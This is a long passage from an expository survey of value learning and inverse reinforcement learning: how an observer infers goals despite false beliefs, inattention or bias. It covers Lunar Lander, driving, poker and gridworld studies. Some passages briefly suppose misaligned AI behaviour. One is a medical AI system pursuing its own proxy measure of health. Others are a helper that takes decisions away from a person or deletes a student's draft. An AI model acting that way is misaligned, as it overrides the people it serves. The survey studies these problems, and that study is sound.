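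Reddy and colleagues then compared ways of inferring the user's goal. An IRL method failed to learn the rewards when it used the real dynamics, but learned them accurately when it used the fitted beliefs instead. A third method estimated rewards and beliefs together, without practice tasks. It did better than chance but much worse than fitting the beliefs first.

Another simulated user thought that the arrow keys set an object's speed, when they set its acceleration. This user kept overshooting the target or leaving the area. The program correctly inferred that the user thought the object had no inertia. But these users, like the agents in the chess and puzzle cases, acted just as the method assumes, so the tests show that the calculation works but not that people behave this way.

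Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, 45 games with corrected controls and 45 without. The program chose among 100 random settings of the game's physics, which varied engine power, game speed and five other quantities. Game speed mattered most, and the players' actions made most sense for a game slower than the real one. With the correction, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also performed 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

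This is good evidence that the fitted physics is useful, but weaker evidence that the players were wrong about the physics, because someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if it were slower. The correction reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would help such a player too. In the published NIPS conference reviews of *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), one referee raised a similar doubt about the simulated users, arguing that people who see what their actions do should learn the controls, so any remaining errors might come from time pressure. Reddy and colleagues themselves mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard.

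Whether the player has a false belief or slow reactions may not matter much for inferring his goal, since the fitted model predicts his actions either way. But it matters a great deal for helping him, because he needs an explanation if he has a false belief and a slower game if his reactions are slow.

The method also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same, which seems unlikely for a beginner. But when participants played without help, they tended to disagree that they had improved over time (3.08 out of 7), so the assumption may be roughly right over 45 games.

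The human study did not test whether the method can infer an unknown goal, because everyone was told to land between the flags. Another NIPS referee suggested asking people to do something slightly different, such as hover, and checking whether the method could detect the difference. That would have been a better test of the paper's main claim.

### The driver who does not notice the ice

Someone can understand a situation and still plan badly because he has overlooked part of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies this in drivers. A driver from North Dakota has probably learned to look out for ice, while one from southern California may hardly notice it. If the Californian drives straight over a frozen patch, an observer who assumes he saw it will conclude he doesn't mind skidding.

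In the model, the driver starts each trip by choosing a set C of objects to pay attention to. He then drives as well as possible for a road that contains only those objects. The probability of each set is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ_k λ_k · n_k)

V(C) is the reward he will actually get if he plans with only the objects in C. |C| is the number of objects in C, which stands for the effort of attending to them. The last term adds his biases, where n_k is the number of objects of type k in C and λ_k is his tendency to notice that type (if positive) or ignore it (if negative).

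Suppose there is a traffic cone in his lane. The penalty is 10 for hitting it and 2 for steering round it, so noticing it gains him 8, or 7 after subtracting 1 for the effort. An unbiased driver notices the cone 99.9% of the time. A bias of −10 against cones lowers the total to −3, and he then notices it only 5% of the time.

For each set of objects, the observer calculates how probable the observed route would be if the driver had noticed only those objects. She weights each probability by P(C), adds them up, and looks for the biases that maximize the total. The latent inference budget model does the same for chess, with search depths in place of sets of objects.

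Banerjee and colleagues first tested this on a small grid with cones, parked cars and ice patches that make a car slip sideways 40% of the time. They also checked whether ordinary IRL could explain the behaviour as a preference. To do this, they simulated 100 trips by a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice. They gave the IRL method his real rewards and let it add a liking for ice, or for ice between cones, and adjust his randomness and discount factor. Even the best fit was poor. The driver had crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted policy largely avoided the second one, drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

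Poor fit of this kind can warn an observer that her assumptions are wrong, but she cannot count on it. Banerjee and colleagues picked a scenario where IRL would struggle and allowed it only two extra rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that if the rewards can take any values, setting each one to log π(a|s), the logarithm of how often the person takes that action in that state, reproduces the observed policy exactly. An observer with a flexible enough reward function would therefore match the driver's choices at every point on the road and see no sign that he had not noticed the ice.

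To test their method on the grid, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50, who each made 125 trips. The method recovered the biases about cones and ice well but did worse on parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, so the driver also misses the reward of 100 for reaching his goal. Noticing a car in his way therefore has a net value of about 197. With a value that high, the formula implies that even a bias of −50 hardly changes the chance that he sees the car, which makes the bias hard to detect from his trips.

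The last experiment put simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a maker of self-driving cars, where the other vehicles followed paths that real people had driven. The simulated drivers noticed only one other vehicle at a time, and their biases concerned how that vehicle was moving. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 such drivers from 80 short trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The observer knew the drivers' rewards in advance. The results are encouraging about inferring attention from a known goal, but the experiment did not test whether an observer could infer both attention and goals from real driving.

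The observer can also misjudge the situation. In *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020), people and a robot completed a shopping list together. Only the person knew the list, and each could pick up only some of the items. A robot that overestimates what its partner can pick up may take her failure to fetch something as a sign that she does not want it. In an experiment with 28 people, a robot performed better when it estimated its partner's abilities along with her goal.

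### When beliefs and goals can be separated

Rawat and Rust show how far behaviour falls short by counting unknowns. In a problem with |S| states and |A| actions, a policy consists of |S|(|A| − 1) separate numbers. The discount factor, rewards and beliefs that might explain it come to

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

With ten states and two actions, the observer must determine 211 unknowns from 10 numbers, and 200 of those unknowns are beliefs. Watching for longer makes the 10 numbers more precise but does not provide any new ones. The poker player's case concerns a more general result of this kind.

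Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which lets them take the person's beliefs from records of what really happens. Rawat and Rust stress that some IRL methods make the same assumption without stating it, even though they learn directly from recorded transitions and never model the environment. These methods would be just as wrong about the lander pilot.

Reddy and colleagues chose to rely on known goals. Some real activities already have known goals, so they don't require practice tasks. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, who clearly want to win. Researchers could therefore work out what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. They still had to assume that the beliefs followed a fairly simple formula.

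**Deadlines** can also help separate what a person wants from what he believes. On the last move before a deadline, only the immediate reward matters, so the choice reveals what he wants. Earlier choices also depend on what he expects to happen next. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of economic research on competing firms, describes a 2021 method by An, Hu and Xiao for recovering beliefs from behaviour over a limited period, provided that neither the rewards nor the beliefs change during it. Without a deadline, the method needs the person to be right about at least one part of the situation. The survey also reports evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs in its competition with McDonald's. Researchers who assumed its beliefs were correct would have substantially underestimated the effect of competition.

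Limited attention makes the problem harder, because what a person notices depends on both his goals and his expectations. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that an observer can in principle recover such a person's beliefs from his decisions, even when those beliefs are wrong. But the observer must first determine his preferences, and can determine only part of those preferences without knowing his beliefs.

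**Stated beliefs** are more direct. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. Some participants gave a probability and others only named a cage. Beliefs were harder to recover from the choices alone, which required a model of how people turn a belief into a choice. But the wording of the question matters. Lunar Lander players without assistance tended to agree that they intuitively understood the physics of the game (4.58 out of 7), although they kept crashing. It would have been more useful to ask them where the lander would be two seconds after they pressed a button.

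The proof mentioned earlier, that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal his rewards, assumes that he knows how both environments work. If the pilot brings his reversed idea of the buttons to a second spacecraft, his actions there are just as ambiguous. Changing the environment helps if it also removes the uncertainty about what he believes, for example if the new controls let him point to a pad on a map.

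**Choices between outcomes** avoid the controls altogether. A pilot who has the buttons reversed can still watch two recorded landings and say which he prefers. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, develop this idea for short clips that stop before the end of the story. They assume that a person scores a clip by

Σ r(s,a) + V(s_T)

where the sum is the reward during the clip, s_T is the state where it stops, and V is what he expects to gain afterwards. His expectations may be wrong. For example, someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly may prefer a clip in which it heads away from the treasure towards a wall, because he thinks that it will come out on the opposite side. An observer who assumes that he knows better will conclude that he likes the wall. If she estimates r and V separately, his mistake goes into V, and r still describes his goal.

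Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general if his goals fit some reward function and he expects the effects of any clip to wear off. Showing him clips that end in the same state also helps, because V then cancels out and only r affects his choice. But some pairs have to start in different states. Otherwise the reward shaping described in the first section would leave every choice unchanged, because V can offset the difference.

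In one test of the method, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid of 25 squares, but one of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same goal from both. However, it needed about 15,000 choices from each person to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than any real person would make for such a small grid. Using clips that ended in the same state reduced the number, and a method that assumed similar rewards for similar squares would presumably need fewer still. The person also has to be able to tell from a clip whether he is getting what he wants, which is easy for a landing but harder for a medical treatment whose effects appear years later.

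## The poker player whose choice fits opposite goals

The observer could work out which pad the pilot probably wanted by first giving him a practice task whose goal she knew. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer who knows no goal in advance cannot rule out any goal from behaviour alone, even if she knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

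They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice (not the diner) is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob. Each player has two private cards, and they share five on the table: 7♥, 10♣, 10♠, Q♣ and K♦. Alice holds two kings, so she has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. That is only one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and let him take the pot, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

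She may call because she wants the money and trusts the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, take his confidence to mean that he has the tens, and call to flatter him with a big win. These goals are exact opposites in this hand, because whatever one player wins the other loses.

| What Alice wants | If she judges by the cards | If she judges by Bob's manner |
|---|---|---|
| The money | She calls | She folds |
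| Bob to win | She folds | She calls |

The call leaves two of the four possibilities, and they have opposite goals. An observer could try to tell them apart by watching Alice in other situations, for example when she has seen Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work if Alice were human, but they argue that it would work only because the observer already assumes a great deal about how people behave.

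### Planners and rewards

In their model, a person consists of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. The puzzle solver's short search and the pilot's mistaken physics are both parts of planners. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows Alice's policy π completely. He can then predict everything she will do, so he learns nothing more by watching her. His only remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward function.

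Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that returns that policy whatever the reward function is. Alice's behaviour is therefore compatible with a love of money, a love of Bob or a hatred of kings.

This ambiguity is worse than the ones in the first section, where knowing the planner limited how much the possible reward functions could differ. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that, for agents who follow a version of the Boltzmann rule, two reward functions produce the same policy only if they differ by reward shaping. Watching the agent in a second environment can help when the planner is known, but it may not help here, because an unknown planner can return whatever the agent does in each environment.

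Even when the planner is known, the reward can remain seriously ambiguous if the planner isn't a standard one. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied agents who, like the diner, discount hyperbolically. They found that IRL generally cannot infer enough about such an agent's reward function to identify the right optimal policy.

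The Bayesian version of IRL does not avoid the problem. To calculate how probable Alice's policy is if she wants R, the observer has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

He cannot do this until he has decided how probable each planner is, and her behaviour does not tell him.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much harm this ignorance could do if someone tried to help Alice. They use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about agents with an unreliable reward signal. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret, which is how much of the reward R is lost by following π instead of the best policy. Then for any policy π that the helper might follow,

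max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the helper does, there is some goal for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the helper can make Alice win $100, make her lose $100, or keep her out of the game. The worst mistake is to make her win $100 when she wanted to lose $100 to Bob, or the reverse, which leaves her $200 from what she wanted. Keeping her out of the game leaves her $100 away in either case, and no other choice has a smaller worst case.

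The bound holds because every reward function has an opposite, and a policy that does well on one does badly on the other. The bound describes only the worst case. A helper who assumes that poker players usually want money will usually do much better, but he cannot infer that from behaviour alone.

### Three absurd explanations

The theorem matters more because some of the wrong explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three of these, which they call degenerate. Suppose Alice calls whenever she has a strong hand and folds whenever she has a weak one. The table lists five pairs that produce this policy. A *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and an *anti-greedy* planner takes the one with the lowest.

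| Planner | What she wants | Rewards with a strong hand | Rewards with a weak hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Money | call 1, fold 0 | call −1, fold 0 |
| Indifferent: plays this way whatever the rewards | Nothing | call 0, fold 0 | call 0, fold 0 |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does | call 1, fold 0 | call 0, fold 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Not to do what she does | call −1, fold 0 | call 0, fold −1 |
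| Anti-greedy | To lose money | call −1, fold 0 | call 1, fold 0 |

The first row is the explanation almost anyone would give. The next three are the degenerate pairs, and the last is the exact opposite of the first.

All five predict the same play, but a helper should act very differently depending on which is true. If Alice wants nothing, every outcome is equally good for her. If she wants to do exactly what she does, she has never made a mistake and nobody can improve on her play. (This is close to the log π(a|s) reward that Rawat and Rust mention.) If she wants to avoid doing what she does, every move she makes is a mistake, and the helper should fold her strong hands and call with her weak ones. In the last case, he should lose her money as fast as he can.

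### Why simplicity does not exclude them

When several theories fit the data, scientists generally prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. They show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be.

Suppose someone has written the shortest program for a compatible pair (p, R). By adding a short instruction to run p on R, he gets a program for the policy π. From π he can build any of the degenerate pairs with a few more lines, such as "ignore the rewards and do what π does", or "pay 1 for what π does and 0 for anything else, then take the highest reward". So for any compatible pair,

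K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where K is the complexity and c is the length of the extra lines. This holds even for the simplest compatible pair.

Simplicity is also little help in choosing between opposite goals. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function R what p does with −R. Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

because the two minus signs cancel. A program for (p, R) therefore needs only a small change to become a program for (−p, −R), which predicts the same behaviour from the opposite goal. In the chess case, the observer assumed equal skill at winning and losing. Without that assumption, someone who loses every game may be a perfect seeker of defeat or a perfect bungler of victory, since both make the same moves. One of the two programs may be slightly shorter, but that could depend on whether the programming language has a shorter word for "highest" or for "lowest".

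An explanation's complexity depends on the language used to write it. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Alice is a single symbol and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and note that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. They require only that the language can express in a few lines steps such as changing a sign or finding the highest reward, as ordinary programming languages can. A language designed to make the sensible explanation short would have the answer built into it.

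Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

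### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and their conclusion about Occam's razor partly depends on this. The usual preference for simplicity halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit, so a degenerate pair only 20 bits longer than the sensible one would be about a million times less probable. If the sensible pair happened to be the simplest, the observer would therefore find it.

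They give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that a sensible planner has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for various goods, an example of *anchoring*. A full description would include the size of this effect for every product and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is not very strong, because a description of the policy needs the same numbers to predict what Alice will pay for chocolate.

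The second argument is better. Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function requires deciding which behaviour counts as a mistake, and people disagree about this even when they agree on what happened. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that the policy does not determine the answer and that the sensible pair of planner and reward function contains extra information.

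The third argument is that people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating goals from mistakes. That is weak evidence that no such rule exists, since physicists have not found a final theory either.

The conjecture would probably be false if the brain contained something like a reward function and a separate planner, because the shortest description of a person would then use them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that it does. It disputes that human behaviour approximately maximises any utility function, partly because people construct their preferences as they go along and hold values that they cannot measure on one scale. If so, the simplest description of Alice would probably not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. The conjecture is therefore plausible, though the three arguments do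 not establish it, and the result about opposite goals does not depend on it.

### Predicting Alice and helping her

The argument does not carry over to physics, where simplicity works well. A physicist could also split the world absurdly, by saying that there are no laws of nature, only a very long list of everything that happens. But two theories in physics usually predict different results for some experiment, and if they never do, it rarely matters which one she uses. Alice's policy already includes the result of every experiment that anyone could do on her behaviour. All the compatible pairs agree on those results, but it matters a great deal to Alice which one a helper acts on.

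The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

Engineers normally improve a model by making it more accurate, but a more accurate model of a person only makes a machine better at imitating her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of her mistakes, which Christiano therefore calls "the main affair". He doubts that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a full account of how preferences lead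 to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

Christiano thinks simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. This fits the cases so far, which mostly involved small tasks with a short list of possible goals or mistakes. He expects the same approach to fail for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

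The choice of pair also decides whether changing someone's behaviour counts as helping her. Suppose Alice buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an observer can describe her as rational throughout, so the purchase shows that she wanted the product. He can also say that the advertisement overrode her judgement and made her act against her own interests. Both descriptions predict the same purchases. The second also carries a risk, because a machine built to serve an irrational person's preferences would often have a reason to take decisions away from her.

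### Evidence from inside her head

The theorems apply to an observer who knows only what Alice does in each situation. He might learn more by examining how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two short programs that could control her. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both could call in this hand, but Alice would seem to want money if she ran the first and to want Bob to win if she ran the second.

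*Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* (2018), by Armstrong, extends this to programs that always choose the same actions as each other, though we would assign them different preferences. This gets around the theorems because they assume that behaviour is the only evidence.

However, the observer has to know what the parts of the program represent. Suppose the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second program is really her chance of losing. The program then calls when she is likely to win, so Alice wants the money and mistook Bob's confidence for a bluff. Changing this one label reverses the goal the observer infers, and the parts of a human brain are not labelled.

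Asking Alice what she wants gives the observer one more action to interpret, because her policy covers speech as well as poker. She could say "I only wanted Bob to like me" even if she wanted money. Machine learning could help detect lies, but only if someone first labels examples, and those labels are human statements that also need interpreting.

Biology gives some guidance, but not directly about what Alice wants. Christiano suspects that the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises would be reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their goals. An observer can also use what he knows about other people, who have similar brains. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, regretted having asked how to interpret one man in isolation, without regard to the kind he belongs to. Comparing Alice with other people helps if the observer already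 knows what they want. Otherwise, he could reverse everyone's goals at once and still predict what they all do.

### The assumptions people share

People constantly judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Many of the experiments in the earlier sections relied on this. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorems apply to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. A normative assumption favours one pair of planner and reward function over another pair that predicts the same behaviour.

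Armstrong gives a small example in *Normative assumptions: regret* (2017). A coin toss decides whether someone receives a sword or an iPhone. He says he is happy when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the phone. His behaviour doesn't reveal which he prefers, because he didn't choose the gift and may just enjoy saying those words. If we assume that people who express regret mean it, we can conclude that he prefers the sword.

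This still does not prove that he is rational. Perhaps he wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and is hopeless at lying. To test this, the observer can let him act in ways that affect his chance of getting the sword. If he keeps trying to get it and saying that he likes it, the rival explanation requires a planner that is sensible when he pursues presents but completely backwards when he speaks. That planner is more complicated, so a preference for simplicity now counts against it. Simplicity becomes useful once the observer has made at least one normative assumption.

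The assumption about regret is only roughly right. People sometimes express feelings they don't have, as when they thank elderly relatives for presents they dislike, and if someone regrets everything, his regret reveals nothing about his preferences. An observer would need further assumptions to tell when regret is genuine.

Armstrong's other essay on the subject, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), shows how much these judgements depend on what people consider relevant. If a customer pays more for something after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone calls it a bias. Now suppose she pays more because the seller complimented her, either privately or on a live broadcast. Armstrong would call her behaviour on the broadcast perfectly rational, and places her response to the private compliment somewhere between bias and rationality. In all three cases something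 other than the product changes how much she pays. We call only the first a clear mistake because we don't think people care about random numbers, but they do care about how others treat them.

A well-known test of irrationality depends on the same kind of judgement. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade C for B, B for A and A for C, and end up with what he started with and less money. A reader of the essay pointed out that this is irrational only if he doesn't enjoy the swapping.

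The philosopher David Lewis had proposed an explicit list of such assumptions decades earlier. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every particle in his body, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis asked how the physical facts determine the rest. He proposed six principles, four of which mainly concern Karl's language. The other two apply directly to Alice:

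- Under the *Principle of Charity*, we should interpret Karl as believing and wanting what he ought to, which in practice means what we would in his place, with allowances for his experience and upbringing.
- Under the *Rationalization Principle*, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

The first principle rules out the Alice who wants only to do whatever she does, since nobody else has that desire. The second rules out the anti-greedy Alice, who always does what she wants least. Neither principle settles whether she wants the money or Bob, because both are ordinary human wishes. But once the absurd explanations are ruled out, the observer can find out by watching her in other situations.

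Lewis thought that such principles partly define the words "belief" and "desire". If so, the anti-greedy Alice is not a serious alternative to the sensible one, because whatever she avoids so reliably is not something she wants. This reply works well against the most absurd pairs but helps less with real mistakes, since the principles hold only "for the most part" and someone still has to decide where the exceptions are. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. He gave the example of a compulsive thief with confused desires, and the diner at the door of the doughnut shop may be another.

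Lewis refused to accept that two different interpretations of Karl's beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. Anyone who showed that they could, he wrote, would "have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He presented this as a creed and offered no proof. For Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, the missing constraints would be the normative assumptions.

### Learning the assumptions from people

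Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" in *Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018). He proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to understand each other and giving them to the machine. One advantage is that the same assumptions would work for everyone, whereas we can't learn what Bob wants by learning what Alice wants.

In the discussion below that essay, a critic objected that the assumptions are just as hard to identify as the preferences, since both are in people's heads and have to be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier but did not think it impossible, because he was willing to consider what happens inside people's heads. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and he suggested treating these labelled mental models as the raw material of preferences.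 *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises his later agenda, which would sort these partial preferences by level and combine them into one utility function, with preferences about preferences coming first.

The critic called this the most promising approach to learning values but thought it was incomplete. When Alice thinks about what Bob wants, her brain contains a model of Bob with its own labels. The observer needs a further assumption about which labels are Alice's, so that he doesn't mistake the ones in her model of Bob for her preferences. The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to do this within ten years.

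Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few weak assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice. They mention an early attempt, described in the next section, in which a program starts from Boltzmann rationality and learns the planner from examples.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

So far the observer has known the whole policy. In practice he sees what the agent does in only some situations and has to predict what it does in others, which is difficult even if he knows the goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines this problem for AI systems that choose the best action according to their own model of the world.

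In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to keep patients healthy. It knows exactly how well each works for ordinary patients. The observer knows this too, and he knows the system's goal. A hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which changes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the disease that the system might have learned. The percentages of healthy patients under each follow from their equations:

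| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| On the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| On the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models agree on everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite choices for the new patients. He therefore cannot predict which treatment the system will choose, even though he knows its goal and knows that it is competent.

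Bellot and colleagues derived a formula for when an observer can rule out a decision by a system in a new situation. Ruling one out is easier when the new conditions were common in the data, and when the observer has watched the system in several environments. An observer who knows only that the environment has changed, but not how, cannot rule out any decision. The observer can put limits on how much harm the system believes its decisions cause, but can never tell from its behaviour whether it believes they are fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

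The observer can predict less if he does not know exactly what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose it has learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of the one its designers recorded. Unless he assumes something about how the two measures are related, he can infer nothing from its past behaviour about its choice for the new patients. If he assumes that the system's own measure indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded measure does, he can conclude that the system rates treatment B at most 0.64 below treatment A, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 1. If he knew the goal exactly, this limit would be 0.4. He cannot rule out either treatment in either case.

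## Gridworld demonstrators with unknown biases

In most of the cases so far, researchers had to specify a mistake, such as a short search, a temptation to eat doughnuts or a wrong idea of the controls, before their method could correct for it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn the mistakes from behaviour instead.

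One example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He has probably underestimated the work, as people tend to. But an observer who attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting may conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that acted on that conclusion might delete the draft so that he could write it again.

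### The demonstrators

The demonstrators are programs that move through gridworlds, which are simple maps made of squares. Each map has 14 by 14 squares, some of them walls, and seven squares carry a reward or a penalty. At every step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays where it is, and a move sometimes slips sideways. Shah and colleagues wrote six kinds of agent:

- The *optimal* agent plans perfectly.
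- The *naive* agent gives in to smaller rewards on its way, like Alice the diner.
- The *sophisticated* agent avoids them by a longer and riskier route, like Beth.
- The *overconfident* agent underestimates the chance of slipping, so it walks close to penalties.
- The *underconfident* agent overestimates that chance and makes long detours.
- The *myopic* agent plans only a few steps ahead and goes to whatever reward is near.

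Each agent also has a noisy version, which applies the Boltzmann formula to the values that its biased planning produces. That makes twelve demonstrators.

### A planner that a program can adjust

A planner, as in the poker player's case, turns a reward function into a policy. Shah and colleagues represent it with a *value iteration network*, a neural network that imitates a standard planning method. Value iteration gives every square a value and updates all the values again and again:

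V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

Here T is the probability of each next state. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 10 once, at the end of a corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After one update, the last square has a value of 10 and the others have 0. After two updates, the square next to it is worth 9, and after three, the next one is worth 8.1. The agent then walks towards higher values.

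The numbers that play the role of T in the network are adjustable. Suitable settings give a nearly optimal planner, while settings that leave out the sideways slips would give an overconfident one. The network is also *differentiable*, so a program can calculate how a small change to any number in it would change the policy. Given the rewards, the program can adjust the planner step by step until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's, and given the planner, it can adjust the rewards in the same way.

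The learner can also adjust the reward function and its model of the planner at once, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can explain the demonstrator's behavior when paired with some planner. Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on every map. This is not enough, because an agent that always seeks the lowest reward also plans in the same way on every map, so they tried two further assumptions.

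**Known rewards.** The program receives the demonstrator's policies and the rewards for 7,000 maps. It trains the planner on these, then keeps it fixed while inferring the rewards on 1,000 other maps. The 7,000 maps serve the same purpose as the practice tasks in the pilot's case.

The program receives 8,000 policies and no rewards. It first creates 7,000 maps of its own, calculates their optimal policies and trains the planner to reproduce them, so the planner starts out near-optimal. It uses this planner to make an initial estimate of the demonstrator's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together, so that the planner can learn the demonstrator's biases without moving too far from good planning.

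Filan (2020), interviewing Shah for a podcast, pointed out that how far from the optimal planner counts as too far depends on incidental settings such as the length of training. Filan suggested an explicit penalty for moving away from the optimal planner. Shah agreed that this seemed better and said that the near-optimal start was just the first approach that came to mind.

### How much reward each method recovered

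Shah and colleagues scored each method by calculating the best policy for the rewards the method had inferred, then measuring the true reward that policy earned as a percentage of the maximum. Their baselines used the same network, trained to plan like an optimal agent or like a Boltzmann agent regardless of how the demonstrator behaved. The last column shows results with the network replaced by an exact planner that assumes an optimal demonstrator.

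| Demonstrator | Assumes optimal | Assumes Boltzmann | Known rewards | Near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Naive | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Sophisticated | 88 | 77 | 92 | 88 | 97 |
| Myopic | 83 | 77 | 81 | 83 | 88 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 82 | 87 | 98 |
| Underconfident | 88 | 75 | 87 | 89 | 99 |
| Optimal, noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
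| Naive, noisy | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Sophisticated, noisy | 52 | 75 | 99 | 77 | 48 |
| Myopic, noisy | 78 | 91 | 96 | 92 | 83 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 | 9 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 87 | 91 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Average | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

On average, both learning methods beat both baselines. But for the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality earned 87%, the same as each learning method. For the six noisy ones, the Boltzmann assumption earned 85% and the near-optimal start 86%. The near-optimal start therefore hardly improves on the better baseline, but it can be used without knowing in advance which baseline is better. Known rewards raised the figure for noisy demonstrators to 92%, but the whole gain over the Boltzmann assumption came from the naive and sophisticated agents.

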